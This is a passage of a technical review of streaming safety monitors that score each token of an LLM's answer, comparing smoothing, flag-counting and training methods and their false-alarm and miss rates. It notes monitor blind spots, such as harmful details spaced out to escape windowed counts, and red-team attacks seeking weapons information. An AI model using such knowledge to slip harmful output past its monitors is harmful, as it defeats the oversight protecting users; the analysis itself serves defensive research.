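Averaging works best when errors do not persist from one token to the next. If the errors in 16 neighbouring scores were independent, their mean would fluctuate only a quarter as much as a single score. An exponential moving average that gives each new score a weight of 2/17 achieves the same reduction. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the mean of the 16 scores would still fluctuate 73% as much as a single score.

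Smoothing can therefore remove a spike at one word, but it can't correct a monitor that misclassifies a whole paragraph of toxicology as instructions. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, report this kind of error in probes that average over 16 tokens. Expert discussions of biology and chemistry use the same terms as harmful requests, and they still trigger false alarms even though the training data included much harmless text from these fields. He and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the way such probes are trained, which rewards finding a few high-scoring places in a text.

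Kramár et al. at Google wanted to avoid the opposite error, in which a small harmful part of a long text is diluted. Their proposed probe for monitoring Gemini picks the highest-scoring token for each of several learned criteria. He et al. cite this design as an example of letting a few tokens dominate. The two positions are partly compatible, because dilution is a bigger risk when monitoring very long inputs, while a few high-scoring tokens are a bigger risk when monitoring conversations between specialists.

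Several studies compromise by averaging token scores within short windows and judging the text by its highest window average. McKenzie and colleagues tested this method for probes that read whole conversations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) applies it with a window of 16 tokens. Kramár and colleagues add learned weights inside each window, so that some tokens count for more than others. With plain averages, the highest window average reaches the threshold exactly when the sliding-window stopping rule would have stopped the answer at some point. Detection and false-alarm rates measured on complete texts therefore also apply to monitoring during generation, as long as each token's score depends only on the text before it. A test that reports only the highest window average does not measure delay, because it does not record when the threshold was crossed.

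Researchers have not settled how far back the average should reach. A moving average with weight 0.5, as in the 2025 post, has the same mean age as a window of three tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found the best results with windows of about 16 tokens. He and colleagues reach further back by applying a moving average with weight 0.1 to scores that are already means of 16 tokens. They describe this as following *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but that paper uses the moving average instead of the window. In the simplified example with b = −3 and h = 3, the average crosses a threshold of 0 after nine harmful tokens with the window alone, seven with the moving average alone, and 16 with both.

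So much smoothing probably does little damage on the texts He and colleagues designed their probe for, which are exchanges about chemical, biological and similar weapons that average about 3,000 tokens. On these texts, their probe beat every other probe they tested. On more general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, it fell up to 1.4% short of the best alternative. They suspect that the short texts leave too little room for sustained evidence to build up, but they also point to looser definitions of harm in those datasets, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

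### Counting flagged tokens

The Streaming Content Monitor uses a counting rule that Li and colleagues call Delay-k. Each token whose score reaches a threshold θ gets a flag, and the system stops the answer as soon as it contains k flags:

stop at the first t for which (number of tokens j ≤ t with sⱼ ≥ θ) ≥ k

With k = 1, this is the single-token rule. The flags do not have to be close together, and they never expire. Unlike an average, a count ignores how far a score is above or below the threshold, so one extreme token adds at most one flag, and harmless tokens cannot cancel a flag.

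Li and colleagues found that precision, the share of stopped answers that are harmful, rises from about 0.84 to about 0.98 as k increases to 10. Recall, the share of harmful answers that the monitor stops, falls from about 0.99 to about 0.91. They suggest a small k for filtering children's content, where missing a harmful answer is worse, and a larger k for customer service, where interruptions annoy users.

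The test set contains about 1,280 harmful and 1,620 harmless answers. If the curve describes this set, false alarms drop from roughly 240 answers to 24, while misses rise from about 13 to 115.

The high precision is also partly due to the large share of harmful answers in FineHarm. At k = 10, the monitor stops about 1.5% of harmless answers, so if only one answer in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be about 0.06. That is still much better than stopping at the first flag, which would give a precision below 0.01.

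The best k for the Streaming Content Monitor was 4 at all three model sizes. For classifiers trained only on complete answers, it was between 5 and 10, with a stricter threshold for each flag. Monitors with less erratic token scores seem to need less accumulation, although the comparison is indirect because Li and colleagues chose k and the threshold θ together.

A larger k delays stopping even when the monitor makes no mistakes. A monitor that reproduced FineHarm's labels perfectly would flag roughly seven in ten words of a harmful sentence, so it would need about six words of harmful text to reach four flags and about 14 to reach ten.

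### Two flags in a row

The token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard needs only two tokens to flag an answer, but they must be consecutive. It flags an answer at a token only if it has classified both that token and the one before it as unsafe or controversial ("controversial" is its label for content whose harmfulness depends on the context). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this debouncing, a term from electronics for ignoring the flicker of a switch, and states that its purpose is to keep detection stable and prevent spurious flags.

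Whether this rule suits a monitor depends on what it has learned to flag. Qwen's training data labels every token after the start of harmful content as harmful, so a well-trained monitor should produce unbroken runs of flags. A monitor trained on FineHarm, which marks only nouns, verbs and adjectives, might flag "find" and "victim" in "find the victim" but not "the", and a rule requiring consecutive flags would miss the pair. This may be a reason to count total flags for the Streaming Content Monitor and consecutive flags for Qwen3Guard, though neither team explains its choice this way.

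Requiring two flagged tokens in a row also does not reliably prevent a single word from ending the answer, because the rare technical terms a monitor is most likely to flag tend to consist of several tokens. If a monitor flags each part of a long chemical name, one harmless mention is enough to end the answer.

No published test appears to measure the effect of the rule by itself. Qwen's report gives results for the token-by-token monitor only with the rule. Fang and colleagues compared several monitors, each with its own default rule, so their results don't separate the effect of the rule from other differences between the monitors. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) used Qwen's rule for all their tests on answers in *Predict, Don't React*. When they varied parts of their own system, they changed how they built the training targets but not the stopping rule.

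With the same scores, a rule that requires two high-scoring tokens in a row can stop only answers that the single-token rule would also have stopped, and it stops them at least one token later. It therefore cannot increase false alarms or reduce misses. How much it changes either is unknown, but a developer could easily find out by running both rules on stored scores.

Kavumba and colleagues' results do show how many errors are left with the rule in place. They tested Qwen3Guard on harmless answers that share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests, and on the 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the first harmful sentence. In the strict setting, which treats controversial content as harmful, the outcome was:

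| Size of Qwen3Guard | False alarms on harmless answers | Misses on harmful answers | First alarm after the marked sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 7.1% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 billion | 4.9% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| 8 billion | 4.6% | 7.9% | 2.2% |

About one in 20 of these deliberately difficult harmless answers still triggered the two larger monitors. Both have a slightly higher false-alarm rate, 5.4%, in the loose setting, which treats controversial content as safe. That should be impossible if both settings used the same scores, because every pair of tokens that counts as harmful in the loose setting also counts in the strict one. An inconsistency of this size could account for some of the small differences between the rows.

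### Why a count that never decays penalises long answers

Delay-k keeps every flag until the end of the answer. A long harmless answer therefore accumulates flags simply because it has more tokens. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless tokens, independently of one another, and the rule stops an answer at the third flag. An answer of 200 tokens will contain 0.4 wrong flags on average, and an answer of 2,000 tokens will contain four. The number of flags approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of at least three with an average of λ is

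1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2)

This comes to 0.8% for λ = 0.4 and 76% for λ = 4. A rule that looks very safe on short answers would interrupt three quarters of the long ones. For comparison, the other counting rules have these false-alarm rates under the same assumptions:

| Rule | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First flag | 33% | 98% |
| Three flags in total | 0.8% | 76% |
| Two flags in a row | 0.08% | 0.8% |

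Requiring two flags in a row also stops more long answers than short ones, but the rate grows only in proportion to length and starts from a much lower level. That low level depends heavily on wrong flags being independent of each other. If the same number of wrong flags always came in pairs, for example because the risky words were two tokens long, the rule would stop 18% of the short answers and 86% of the long ones. The total count would still do somewhat better than the first-flag rule, because reaching three flags would take two such words.

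Testing on answers of moderate length can hide the problem. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words and harmless ones about 216, so a rule that is more likely to stop longer answers scores better on this dataset partly because of length. The largest Streaming Content Monitor stopped 2.3% of harmless answers with k = 4, but that rate may be a poor guide to its behaviour on a harmless 2,000-word essay, which is about nine times as long as the average harmless answer. Li and colleagues do not break down false alarms by length, so the size of the effect on their monitor is unknown.

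Raising k for all answers is a poor remedy. To bring the false-alarm rate for 2,000-token answers below 1% in the example, the rule would have to require ten flags, and it would then miss many harmful answers that are too short to collect that many. A threshold that rises with the number of tokens would avoid this problem early in an answer, but it would make the monitor less and less sensitive later, when the answer may turn harmful.

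Letting old flags expire works better. If the rule requires three flags within the last 20 tokens, the same monitor stops about 0.3% of harmless 2,000-token answers instead of 76%. Counting flags in a fixed window is equivalent to averaging them, so this rule is the same as stopping when the mean over the last 20 tokens reaches 3/20. An exponential moving average of the flags has a similar effect and needs only one stored number. CUSUM, an older statistical test, keeps a running total of the evidence that falls with each harmless token but never below zero.

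A count that forgets old flags can miss harmful details that are spread out, which is another form of the minimum-run problem. An answer that reveals one harmful detail every 15 tokens never has three flags within 20 tokens, whereas the count that never decays would reach its third flag after little more than 30 tokens.

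## Training token scores with one label for the whole answer

Averages and counts combine a monitor's token scores without changing them. A developer can also change the scores by training the monitor differently. It can be trained on token labels, but people are slow to write them and the rule behind FineHarm produces crude ones. Whole-answer labels take much less work to produce, because a person or an existing guard model judges the finished text only once. Cunningham and colleagues took their probe's labels from a larger classifier that had rated each complete exchange between a user and the model. Plain yes-or-no labels from their synthetic training data worked about as well.

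A whole-answer label does not show where the harm is, yet the monitor has to score every token. A developer could apply the label to the last token only. *Kelp* argues that this encourages late alarms and leaves the earlier scores unconstrained, although the monitor can end the answer based on any one of them. The developer could instead apply the label at every token, but this causes problems at the beginning of answers.

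### Two answers with the same opening

Two training answers to the same question both begin with the opening used earlier, "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". One continues with "a licence" and is labelled harmless, while the other continues with reagents and quantities and is labelled harmful. Because the question and the opening are the same, the monitor has to give the opening the same score s in both answers.

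Training adjusts a monitor to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The standard loss for a yes-or-no label is cross-entropy, which equals −ln s if the label is harmful and −ln(1 − s) if it is harmless. For each token of the shared opening, the two answers contribute:

| Score on the opening | Loss, harmful answer | Loss, harmless answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.93 |
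| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.41 |

The total is smallest at a score of 0.5, even though the opening contains nothing harmful. With more than two answers, the best score is the share of harmful answers among all training answers with that opening.

A score of 0.5 is the correct forecast of the label, since the opening leads to harm in one of two cases. But that share reflects the training data, where harmful answers are far more common than in real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also want the monitor to treat a harmless prefix as harmless, whatever comes later.

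A score of 0.5 would not end an answer by itself if the threshold were 0.9, but it does make a mistaken stop more likely. Suppose a monitor averages logits over a 16-token window with a threshold of 1, and risky tokens have a logit of 3. If the surrounding text has a logit of −3, it takes 11 risky tokens in the window to trigger a stop. If training has pushed the surrounding text up to a logit of 0 (a score of 0.5), it takes six.

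### Using the highest score so far

Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they trained the output monitor in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The monitor is a language model with an added layer that predicts the label of the full answer after every token. Its training loss sums the cross-entropy of these predictions over all prefixes and adds a next-token prediction term that keeps the monitor from drifting too far from an ordinary language model.

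They considered two ways to turn token scores into the prediction for a prefix. The direct way uses the newest score. The other uses the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far:

pₜ = max(s₁, …, sₜ)

This matches the single-token rule, under which a later, lower score cannot undo a stop.

The cumulative maximum also makes a high score on a shared opening more costly. Suppose the opening is u tokens long and both answers continue for another v tokens, with low scores in the harmless one and high scores in the harmful one. A low score on the opening adds to the harmful answer's loss only during the opening, for u prefixes. A high score adds to the harmless answer's loss until the end, for u + v prefixes. The total that depends on the opening is

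−u · ln s − (u + v) · ln(1 − s)

and it is smallest at s = u / (2u + v). If the continuation is as long as the opening, the best score drops from 0.5 to 0.33. If it is ten times as long, the best score is 0.08.

For the same reason, an isolated spike adds more to the loss with the cumulative maximum. In series A, the harmless sentence about a wartime bomb, the summed loss is 4.6 with direct scores and 28.4 with the cumulative maximum, because the peak at "bomb" counts at that token and at each of the six that follow.

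Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance but can make training unstable. They give no figures for the gain. Training changes the monitor only through the scores that enter the loss, so once "bomb" appears, the other words in series A have no influence. Early in training, the highest score in a harmful answer may fall on an arbitrary word, and training would then raise that word's score.

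Their solution is to change gradually from one prediction to the other:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0, so every token contributes at first. It rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, by which time the monitor should be able to identify reasonably well which words matter.

### Giving more weight to high scores

Cunningham and colleagues keep every token in the loss but let the high-scoring ones count for more. Each token's cross-entropy gets the weight

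wₜ = exp(zₜ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zₜ is the logit at token t, the sum runs over all tokens of the answer, and T is a constant called the temperature. This way of turning scores into weights that add up to 1 is called a softmax. At a very low temperature only the highest logit matters, and at a very high one all tokens count equally. The researchers used T = 1. In their probe, zₜ is the mean of the last 16 logits, but single logits show the effect more clearly.

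For an answer of three tokens with logits of −3, 0 and 3, the calculation is:

| Logit | Weight | Loss if harmful | Weighted | Loss if harmless | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.69 | 0.033 | 0.69 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.05 | 0.046 | 3.05 | 2.897 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.09 | | 2.93 |

With equal weights, the average loss would be 1.26 whether the answer is labeled harmful or harmless. With softmax weights, it is about 34 times as high for the harmless label as for the harmful one.

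If the answer is harmful, the token with a logit of −3 could be a word from before the harm began. The monitor should give such a word a low score, and that score adds almost nothing to the loss. If the answer is harmless, the logit of 3 is a confident false alarm and accounts for nearly all of the loss. Cunningham and colleagues justify this asymmetry on the grounds that a single alarm blocks everything that follows.

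The weights depend on the logit itself and not on its distance from zero, because otherwise a logit of −3 would count as much as a logit of 3. The loss of the harmful answer above would then rise from 0.09 to 1.53. Most of that loss would come from the low score before the harm, and training would again push that score up.

The same arithmetic settles the case of the shared opening. Let the opening and each continuation be four tokens long, with logits of 3 in the harmful continuation and −3 in the harmless one. The combined loss of the two answers depends on the opening's logit as follows:

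| | Opening at 0 | Opening at −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.74 | 1.60 |
| Softmax weights | 0.74 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, training prefers an undecided score on the opening. With softmax weights, it prefers a confidently harmless one.

This works only once the monitor can recognise the harmful part. At the start of training all logits are similar, so the weights are nearly equal and the original problem remains. The list of reagents then begins to score higher, because such lists appear mostly in answers labelled harmful, and the weight moves to it. If the monitor never learns to recognise the harm in some answer, for example because it is in code, the weight stays spread over the whole text and training keeps raising the scores of ordinary words.

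With softmax weighting, the score also no longer estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. The monitor can give an opening a low score even if half of the answers that begin that way turn out to be harmful. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 therefore has no fixed meaning, and an operator has to set it by testing.

### Smoothing and weighting together

During training, Cunningham and colleagues apply the weights to averaged logits. Averaging over a four-token window reduces the weighted loss for series A from 3.97, nearly all of it from the word "bomb", to 0.33. A probe trained with smoothing can still give an isolated risky word a high score, because averaging reduces its effect on the loss, and only has to avoid long runs of high scores in harmless text. This is probably easier for a linear probe, which can do little more than add up evidence from the activations at one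 token.

To measure how much each technique contributed, the researchers trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with smoothing, with weighting, with both and with neither. They tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers' work was in the training data. As in the test of window lengths, each probe refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

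An attack succeeded if a language model judged the complete answer harmful and the probe never raised an alarm. The success rate was highest for the probe with neither smoothing nor weighting. Each technique alone lowered it, and the two together lowered it most, to about 1.4%. The combination also did better than the cumulative maximum and the gradual shift towards it. Those two methods might compare better in the setting Sharma and colleagues developed them for, where training changes a whole language model and not just a linear probe.

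All the probes refuse the same share of ordinary WildChat conversations, so the experiment compares how many attacks they miss. Probes with smoothing and weighting miss fewer. An operator could instead raise the threshold to refuse less, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many refusals this would prevent, and they did not count early refusals directly.

Monitors with equal refusal rates on WildChat can also have different rates on other data. Even with both techniques, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, though both had the same refusal-rate limit on WildChat.

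The timing of the alarms did not affect the result either. An alarm at the last token of a harmful answer counted as a successful defence, even if the user would already have read the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the attack success rate look lower than it is.

### Keeping only the highest scores

Softmax weighting reduces the influence of low-scoring tokens but never removes it. Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, keep only the K highest logits of each answer (top-K pooling) before applying the softmax-weighted loss. With K = 16, a harmless opening has no effect on the loss of a harmful answer if at least 16 later tokens score higher.

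An automated search produced this method. An AI agent edited the training code overnight and ran 177 trials, keeping a change only if it raised the F1 score on 2,000 validation answers. Replacing the sliding-window mean with the 16 highest logits raised the score by 0.76 points. Using anywhere from 8 to 32 of the highest logits gave scores within 0.2 points of that result.

The 0.76-point gain is small. It would correspond to roughly 15 of the 2,000 validation answers if half of them were harmful. The agent also judged every trial on the same answers and kept whatever scored higher, so part of the improvement may be luck. A guard model supplied the labels, so a higher F1 score means closer agreement with that model, including its mistakes.

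Li and Xue, too, explain their gain by dilution. This is hard to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that smoothing during training helps. The 16 highest logits can come from anywhere in the text, so top-K pooling does not favor consecutive evidence. It also makes no allowance for isolated spikes. In series A, "bomb" would be among the highest logits and would receive almost all of the weight, so training would have to lower its score.

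The disagreement may come from how the two groups chose their probes. The agent chose by F1 score on complete answers, and F1 weights false alarms and misses about equally. Cunningham and colleagues allowed only one refusal in 1,000 ordinary conversations, and with a limit that strict, even rare spikes determine the threshold. Li and Xue's probe also includes a small neural network, which may be better than a linear probe at learning that the word "bomb" is harmless in text about a museum.

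No test has shown how top-K pooling affects early refusals. In their experiments during generation, Li and Xue used an earlier probe they had trained with the sliding-window mean.

Those experiments illustrate that a default threshold has little meaning for scores trained this way. On 1,000 English answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful, the probe caught about 175 harmful answers and raised about 13 false alarms with a threshold of 0 on the logit scale. After Li and Xue tuned the threshold for the best F1 score, it caught about 395 and raised about 99 false alarms. The change of language probably contributed to this difference, because they had trained the probe on Chinese data.

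### Making token scores agree with the verdict

The Streaming Content Monitor combines both kinds of label. Li and colleagues trained it on FineHarm's token labels, which already mark the words of a harmless opening as harmless, and added a second scorer that judges the complete answer from its last token. A further term in the loss, the consistency loss, connects the two. It expresses the rule that if the whole answer is harmful, at least one token must be harmful:

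consistency loss = −ln(1 − c + c · m)

Here c is the second scorer's probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest token score. If c is 0.95 and m is 0.10, the loss is 1.93. If m rises to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.10.

The consistency loss raises token scores in harmful answers but does almost nothing to lower a high token score in a harmless one. If the second scorer gives the answer a low harm score, c = 0.05, and one token still scores 0.98, the loss is 0.001. Only the token labels push such scores down.

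Li and colleagues trained the monitor with and without this term at three sizes. Converted from their recall figures, the error rates were:

| Size | False alarms without | False alarms with | Misses without | Misses with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 1.1% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The consistency loss reduced misses at every monitor size. At the smallest and largest sizes, it also tripled false alarms, as one would expect from the one-way rule. The largest monitor had about 62 fewer misses and about 25 more false alarms on the test set. The middle-sized monitor had fewer of both, and the reason is unclear.

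Li and colleagues conclude that the term balances the two kinds of error and improves performance overall, and the average F1 score rose at all three monitor sizes. An operator who mainly wants to avoid interrupting harmless answers might still prefer to leave the term out. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, adding it would make the largest monitor raise about 1,500 more false alarms per 100,000 answers and catch about five more harmful ones.

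### Fixing the beginning and the end

Kelp needs no token labels. Its developers at Alibaba rely instead on an assumption about the shape of harmful answers, namely that they begin harmlessly and stay harmful once they have become so. They call the resulting loss anchored temporal consistency. It has three parts:

- Cross-entropy on the first ten tokens, with the label harmless for every answer, and on the last ten tokens, with the answer's own label.
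- A penalty on the average change in score from one token to the next, which discourages jumps in either direction.
- A penalty on falling scores, since an answer that has become harmful should not return to harmless.

The formula printed for the last part penalises rising scores if the scores measure harm, so it probably contains a sign error.

The loss handles the first ten tokens of the shared opening by giving both answers the same label there. Between the two ends of the answer, the penalties on changes favour scores that rise once and stay up. The changes in logit total 14 in series A, including 7 from falls, and 7 in series B, the harmful answer, including 1 from falls.

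Without the labels at the end, the penalty on falling scores could make the false alarm worse, because a monitor could avoid the fall after "bomb" by keeping the score high for the rest of the sentence. The labels require a harmless answer to end with low scores, so the monitor has to avoid the fall by keeping the score low at "bomb" too.

To check the assumption that answers begin harmlessly, the developers asked a language model, Kimi-K2, to find the first harmful word in each sample. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of samples, so the harmless label at the start is correct for nearly all answers. In most samples the harm began much later than the tenth word, and the loss does not determine where in the long middle of the answer the score should rise.

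On one set of prompts, F1 rose as the number of labelled anchor tokens at each end of the answer grew from one to six, but fell when there were too many. The developers suspect that too many fixed labels suppress useful spikes in the token scores and spread labelling errors.

Kelp was trained and tested on StreamGuardBench, a collection of 268,000 answers built for this purpose. Ten open models, five of which also accept images, answered prompts from four existing safety datasets. A monitor therefore reads text generated by the model it protects, whereas most earlier datasets contain answers from other models or from people. Kimi-K2 labelled most of the answers after its labels matched human judgement 97% of the time in a trial. Each label covers a whole answer, so the benchmark can show whether a monitor stopped the right answers but not whether it stopped them at the right point.

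In this set-up, monitors transferred unevenly between models. Kelp protected Qwen3-8B almost as well when trained on answers from the closely related Qwen3-14B as when trained on Qwen3-8B's own answers. It did notably worse when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and the gap was largest when any single token could stop the answer.

Kelp also has a memory, a compact running summary of the answer that it updates at each token. The developers tested the memory and the anchored loss separately on Qwen3-8B, starting from a simple probe with the label on the last token only. The F1 scores were:

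| Version | WildGuard, last token | WildGuard, any token | S-Eval, last token | S-Eval, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 24.1 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 78.4 |
| With anchored loss | 66.7 | 41.2 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| With memory | 84.3 | 50.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| With both | 84.6 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 92.5 |

On the WildGuard prompts, the version with memory judges answers well at the last token, but its F1 score drops by 33 points, to 50.9, when any token can stop the answer. If it caught all 284 harmful answers, that score would mean about 550 false alarms among the 1,441 harmless ones. Adding the anchored loss removes almost all of the drop. This is the clearest sign that training intermediate scores, and not only the final one, can keep a single token from stopping a harmless answer.

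The effect of the anchored loss depends on the data and on the rest of the monitor. Without the memory, the loss made the any-token result on WildGuard worse. On S-Eval, the version with memory had no such gap to begin with, and the loss added only 2.4 points. A running memory changes slowly by design, but a simple probe that scores each token from its own activations may be unable to produce the steady curve that the loss is meant to produce.

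To compare Kelp with the Streaming Content Monitor, its developers also trained it on FineHarm without the token labels. Kelp raised false alarms on 2.0% of harmless answers when judged by the last token. When any token could stop the answer, it raised false alarms on 3.6% and missed 0.9% of harmful answers. The largest Streaming Content Monitor, which was trained on token labels and stopped an answer only after four flagged tokens, raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. The average F1 scores were almost identical, at 97.6 and 97.5, although Kelp's training adjusted only about 20 million added parameters, while Li and colleagues retrained all 7 billion of their monitor's parameters.

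## Marking where harm begins or predicting what comes next

A monitor trained on whole-answer labels has to infer which part of a harmful answer should get a high score. A developer can make this easier by having other language models continue each prefix many times and using the continuations to set the prefix's target score. The continuations can help locate where harm begins or predict how the answer will end. Accumulation relies on evidence building up in text already written, whereas these methods change what the score at a single token means. Most of them then also accumulate the scores.

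### Finding the onset with sampled continuations

In October 2025, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* described how the team turned whole-answer labels into token labels. For an answer already labelled unsafe or controversial, the procedure is:

1. Cut the answer off after each token and have several language models continue the prefix, several times over.
2. Judge every completed text with the version of Qwen3Guard that reads whole answers. The prefix passes this test if at least 85% of the texts come out unsafe or controversial.
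3. Show the prefix alone to a second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and ask whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what follows.
4. Take the first token that passes both tests as the onset. That token and all later ones get the answer's own label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

Qwen chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments. The third step is needed because a model that has begun to comply with a harmful request may go on to produce harm whatever the last word was. Without that step, a harmless word such as "Sure" could be marked as the onset. The continuations guard against marking the onset at words that only look harmful. If a harmful answer opened with the sentence about the wartime bomb, the second model might flag "Someone hid a bomb", but most continuations of those words would be harmless.

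This also resolves the case of the two answers that share the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The opening is now labelled harmless in both, so the best score for it is close to 0 instead of 0.5. However, labelling this way takes more computation. With ten continuations per prefix, a 300-token answer requires generating and judging 3,000 texts.

Qwen reports that the token-by-token monitor scores around two F1 points below the version that reads complete text. For answers alone, the gap is 1.9 to 2.8 points in English, depending on the monitor's size, and 1.8 to 3.6 points across all the languages tested. Part of the gap may arise because the complete-text version writes out its verdict, while the token-by-token version uses a small added classifier.

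Kavumba and colleagues also checked the monitor's timing on the 813 harmful answers with a marked first harmful sentence. The monitor's first flag fell inside that sentence in nearly 86% of them. However, they note that in 91% of these answers the marked sentence is the first one. A monitor that flagged every answer at its first word would therefore have scored 91%.

### Token scores from a guard that reads whole answers

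NExT-Guard, a method by Fang and colleagues, needs neither token labels nor continuations. They argue that a guard that classifies complete answers has to accumulate evidence as it processes the text, so its activations should already distinguish risky tokens from harmless ones. NExT-Guard extracts this information with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each token's activations as a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

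To find the relevant features, the researchers take a collection of answers with whole-answer labels and record each feature's highest activation in each answer. They then compute how well each feature separates the two groups:

separation = (mean in harmful answers − mean in harmless answers) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

Suppose a feature peaks at 5 on average in harmful answers and at 2 in harmless ones. If the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, its separation is 2. If both are 3, its separation is 0.5. NExT-Guard keeps the features with the highest separation, typically 32, and scores each token by summing their activations, each multiplied by the feature's separation. A feature that responds to "bomb" in both histories and instructions has similar means in the two groups, so its separation is low and it isn't kept.

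The method still stops an answer at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. Fang and colleagues use the highest activation because they expect specific keywords or short phrases to trigger the risk, which is the opposite of the assumption behind smoothing.

On three sets of answers, NExT-Guard reached an average F1 of 84.3, compared with 77.7 for the guard whose activations it reads. All of the gain comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the guard 63.2. On the other two, it scored 2.2 and 3.6 points below the guard. The SafeRLHF comparison also understates the guard's performance, since the guard reaches 70.5 there in Qwen's own tests when controversial content counts as harmful. Fang and colleagues drew their labelled examples from public safety benchmarks, so the features they selected may simply fit SafeRLHF's definition of harm better than the guard does.

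The method also worked with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model not trained as a guard, and F1 stayed between 80 and 85. Much of the information therefore seems to be there before any safety training, and the labelled examples serve to pick it out.

### Forecasting the harm still to come

In April 2026, Kavumba and colleagues presented StreamGuard, a guard model that learns to predict how harmful the finished answer will be. For each prefix they sample M continuations and set the target to the average verdict:

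target = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_M) / M

Here h₁ is a judge's harm score, between 0 and 1, for the answer completed with the first continuation, h₂ is the score with the second, and so on. The 16 continuations come from four language models, four from each, and the judge is the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard. The last token of a training answer gets that answer's actual label.

If three of ten continuations of the earlier opening about the compound list reagents and quantities, and the other seven mention a licence or a supplier, the target is 0.3. Training then pushes the monitor's score for the opening towards 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. The table compares this target with the labels from other methods. All four prefixes come from answers that end up harmful, and the counts are invented.

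| Text so far | Harmful continuations | Whole-answer label at every token | Onset label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" | 3 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "To build a bomb, first you must" | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the first instructions | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

If every token inherits the label of its answer, "The" is labeled harmful whenever it begins a harmful answer. Forecasting gives it a low target, because most texts that begin with "The" turn out harmless. For the same reason, a good forecaster should give "Someone hid a bomb" a low score after a question about a museum, which would prevent the spike in series A.

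The prompt can undo this advantage. The models are given the user's request along with the prefix they continue, so after a jailbreak that works eight times in ten, even the opening word "The" would have a target of about 0.8. Kavumba and colleagues acknowledge that the models must not make every opening look dangerous or refuse so often that they hide the risk.

The third row of the table, an example from their paper, shows why the monitor may stop text that is harmless so far. "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions, but its forecast is far above a threshold of 0.5. One of the ten continuations is harmless, perhaps a line of dialogue in a detective story, and the monitor would cut it off too.

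Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard with Qwen's rule of two flagged tokens in a row, so their results combine forecasting with a little accumulation. The version with 8 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 81.9 on six sets of answers. Qwen's token-by-token monitor scored 80.4 at the same size and 81.0 at 4 billion parameters. On the 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard missed 4.9% and Qwen's monitor missed 7.9%, both at 8 billion parameters.

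StreamGuard catches more harm, but it does not clearly raise fewer false alarms. On the harmless answers with risky vocabulary, the two large monitors had nearly equal false-alarm rates of 4.5% and 4.6%. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard did worse than Qwen's 4-billion-parameter version, at 6.0% against 4.9%.

Kavumba and colleagues also changed how they combine the verdicts on the 16 continuations. An alarm counts as on time if it comes before the end of the marked sentence. The second column applies each rule to the example with three harmful continuations out of ten:

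| Target for a prefix | 3 of 10 harmful | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Median | 0 | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 81.2 |
| Highest verdict | 1 | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Lowest verdict | 0 | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

Using the lowest verdict raises the target only when every continuation is harmful, which is similar to Qwen's 85% requirement. This produces the fewest false alarms but the most late alarms. Using the highest verdict has the opposite effect.

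The choice of models that write the continuations matters about as much. With only Llama 3 8B, the monitor stopped 93.8% of the harmful answers on time and had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, compared with 85.9% and 4.4% with only Qwen2.5 7B. Because the forecast target depends on which model writes the continuations, an operator would ideally use the model that the monitor will protect.

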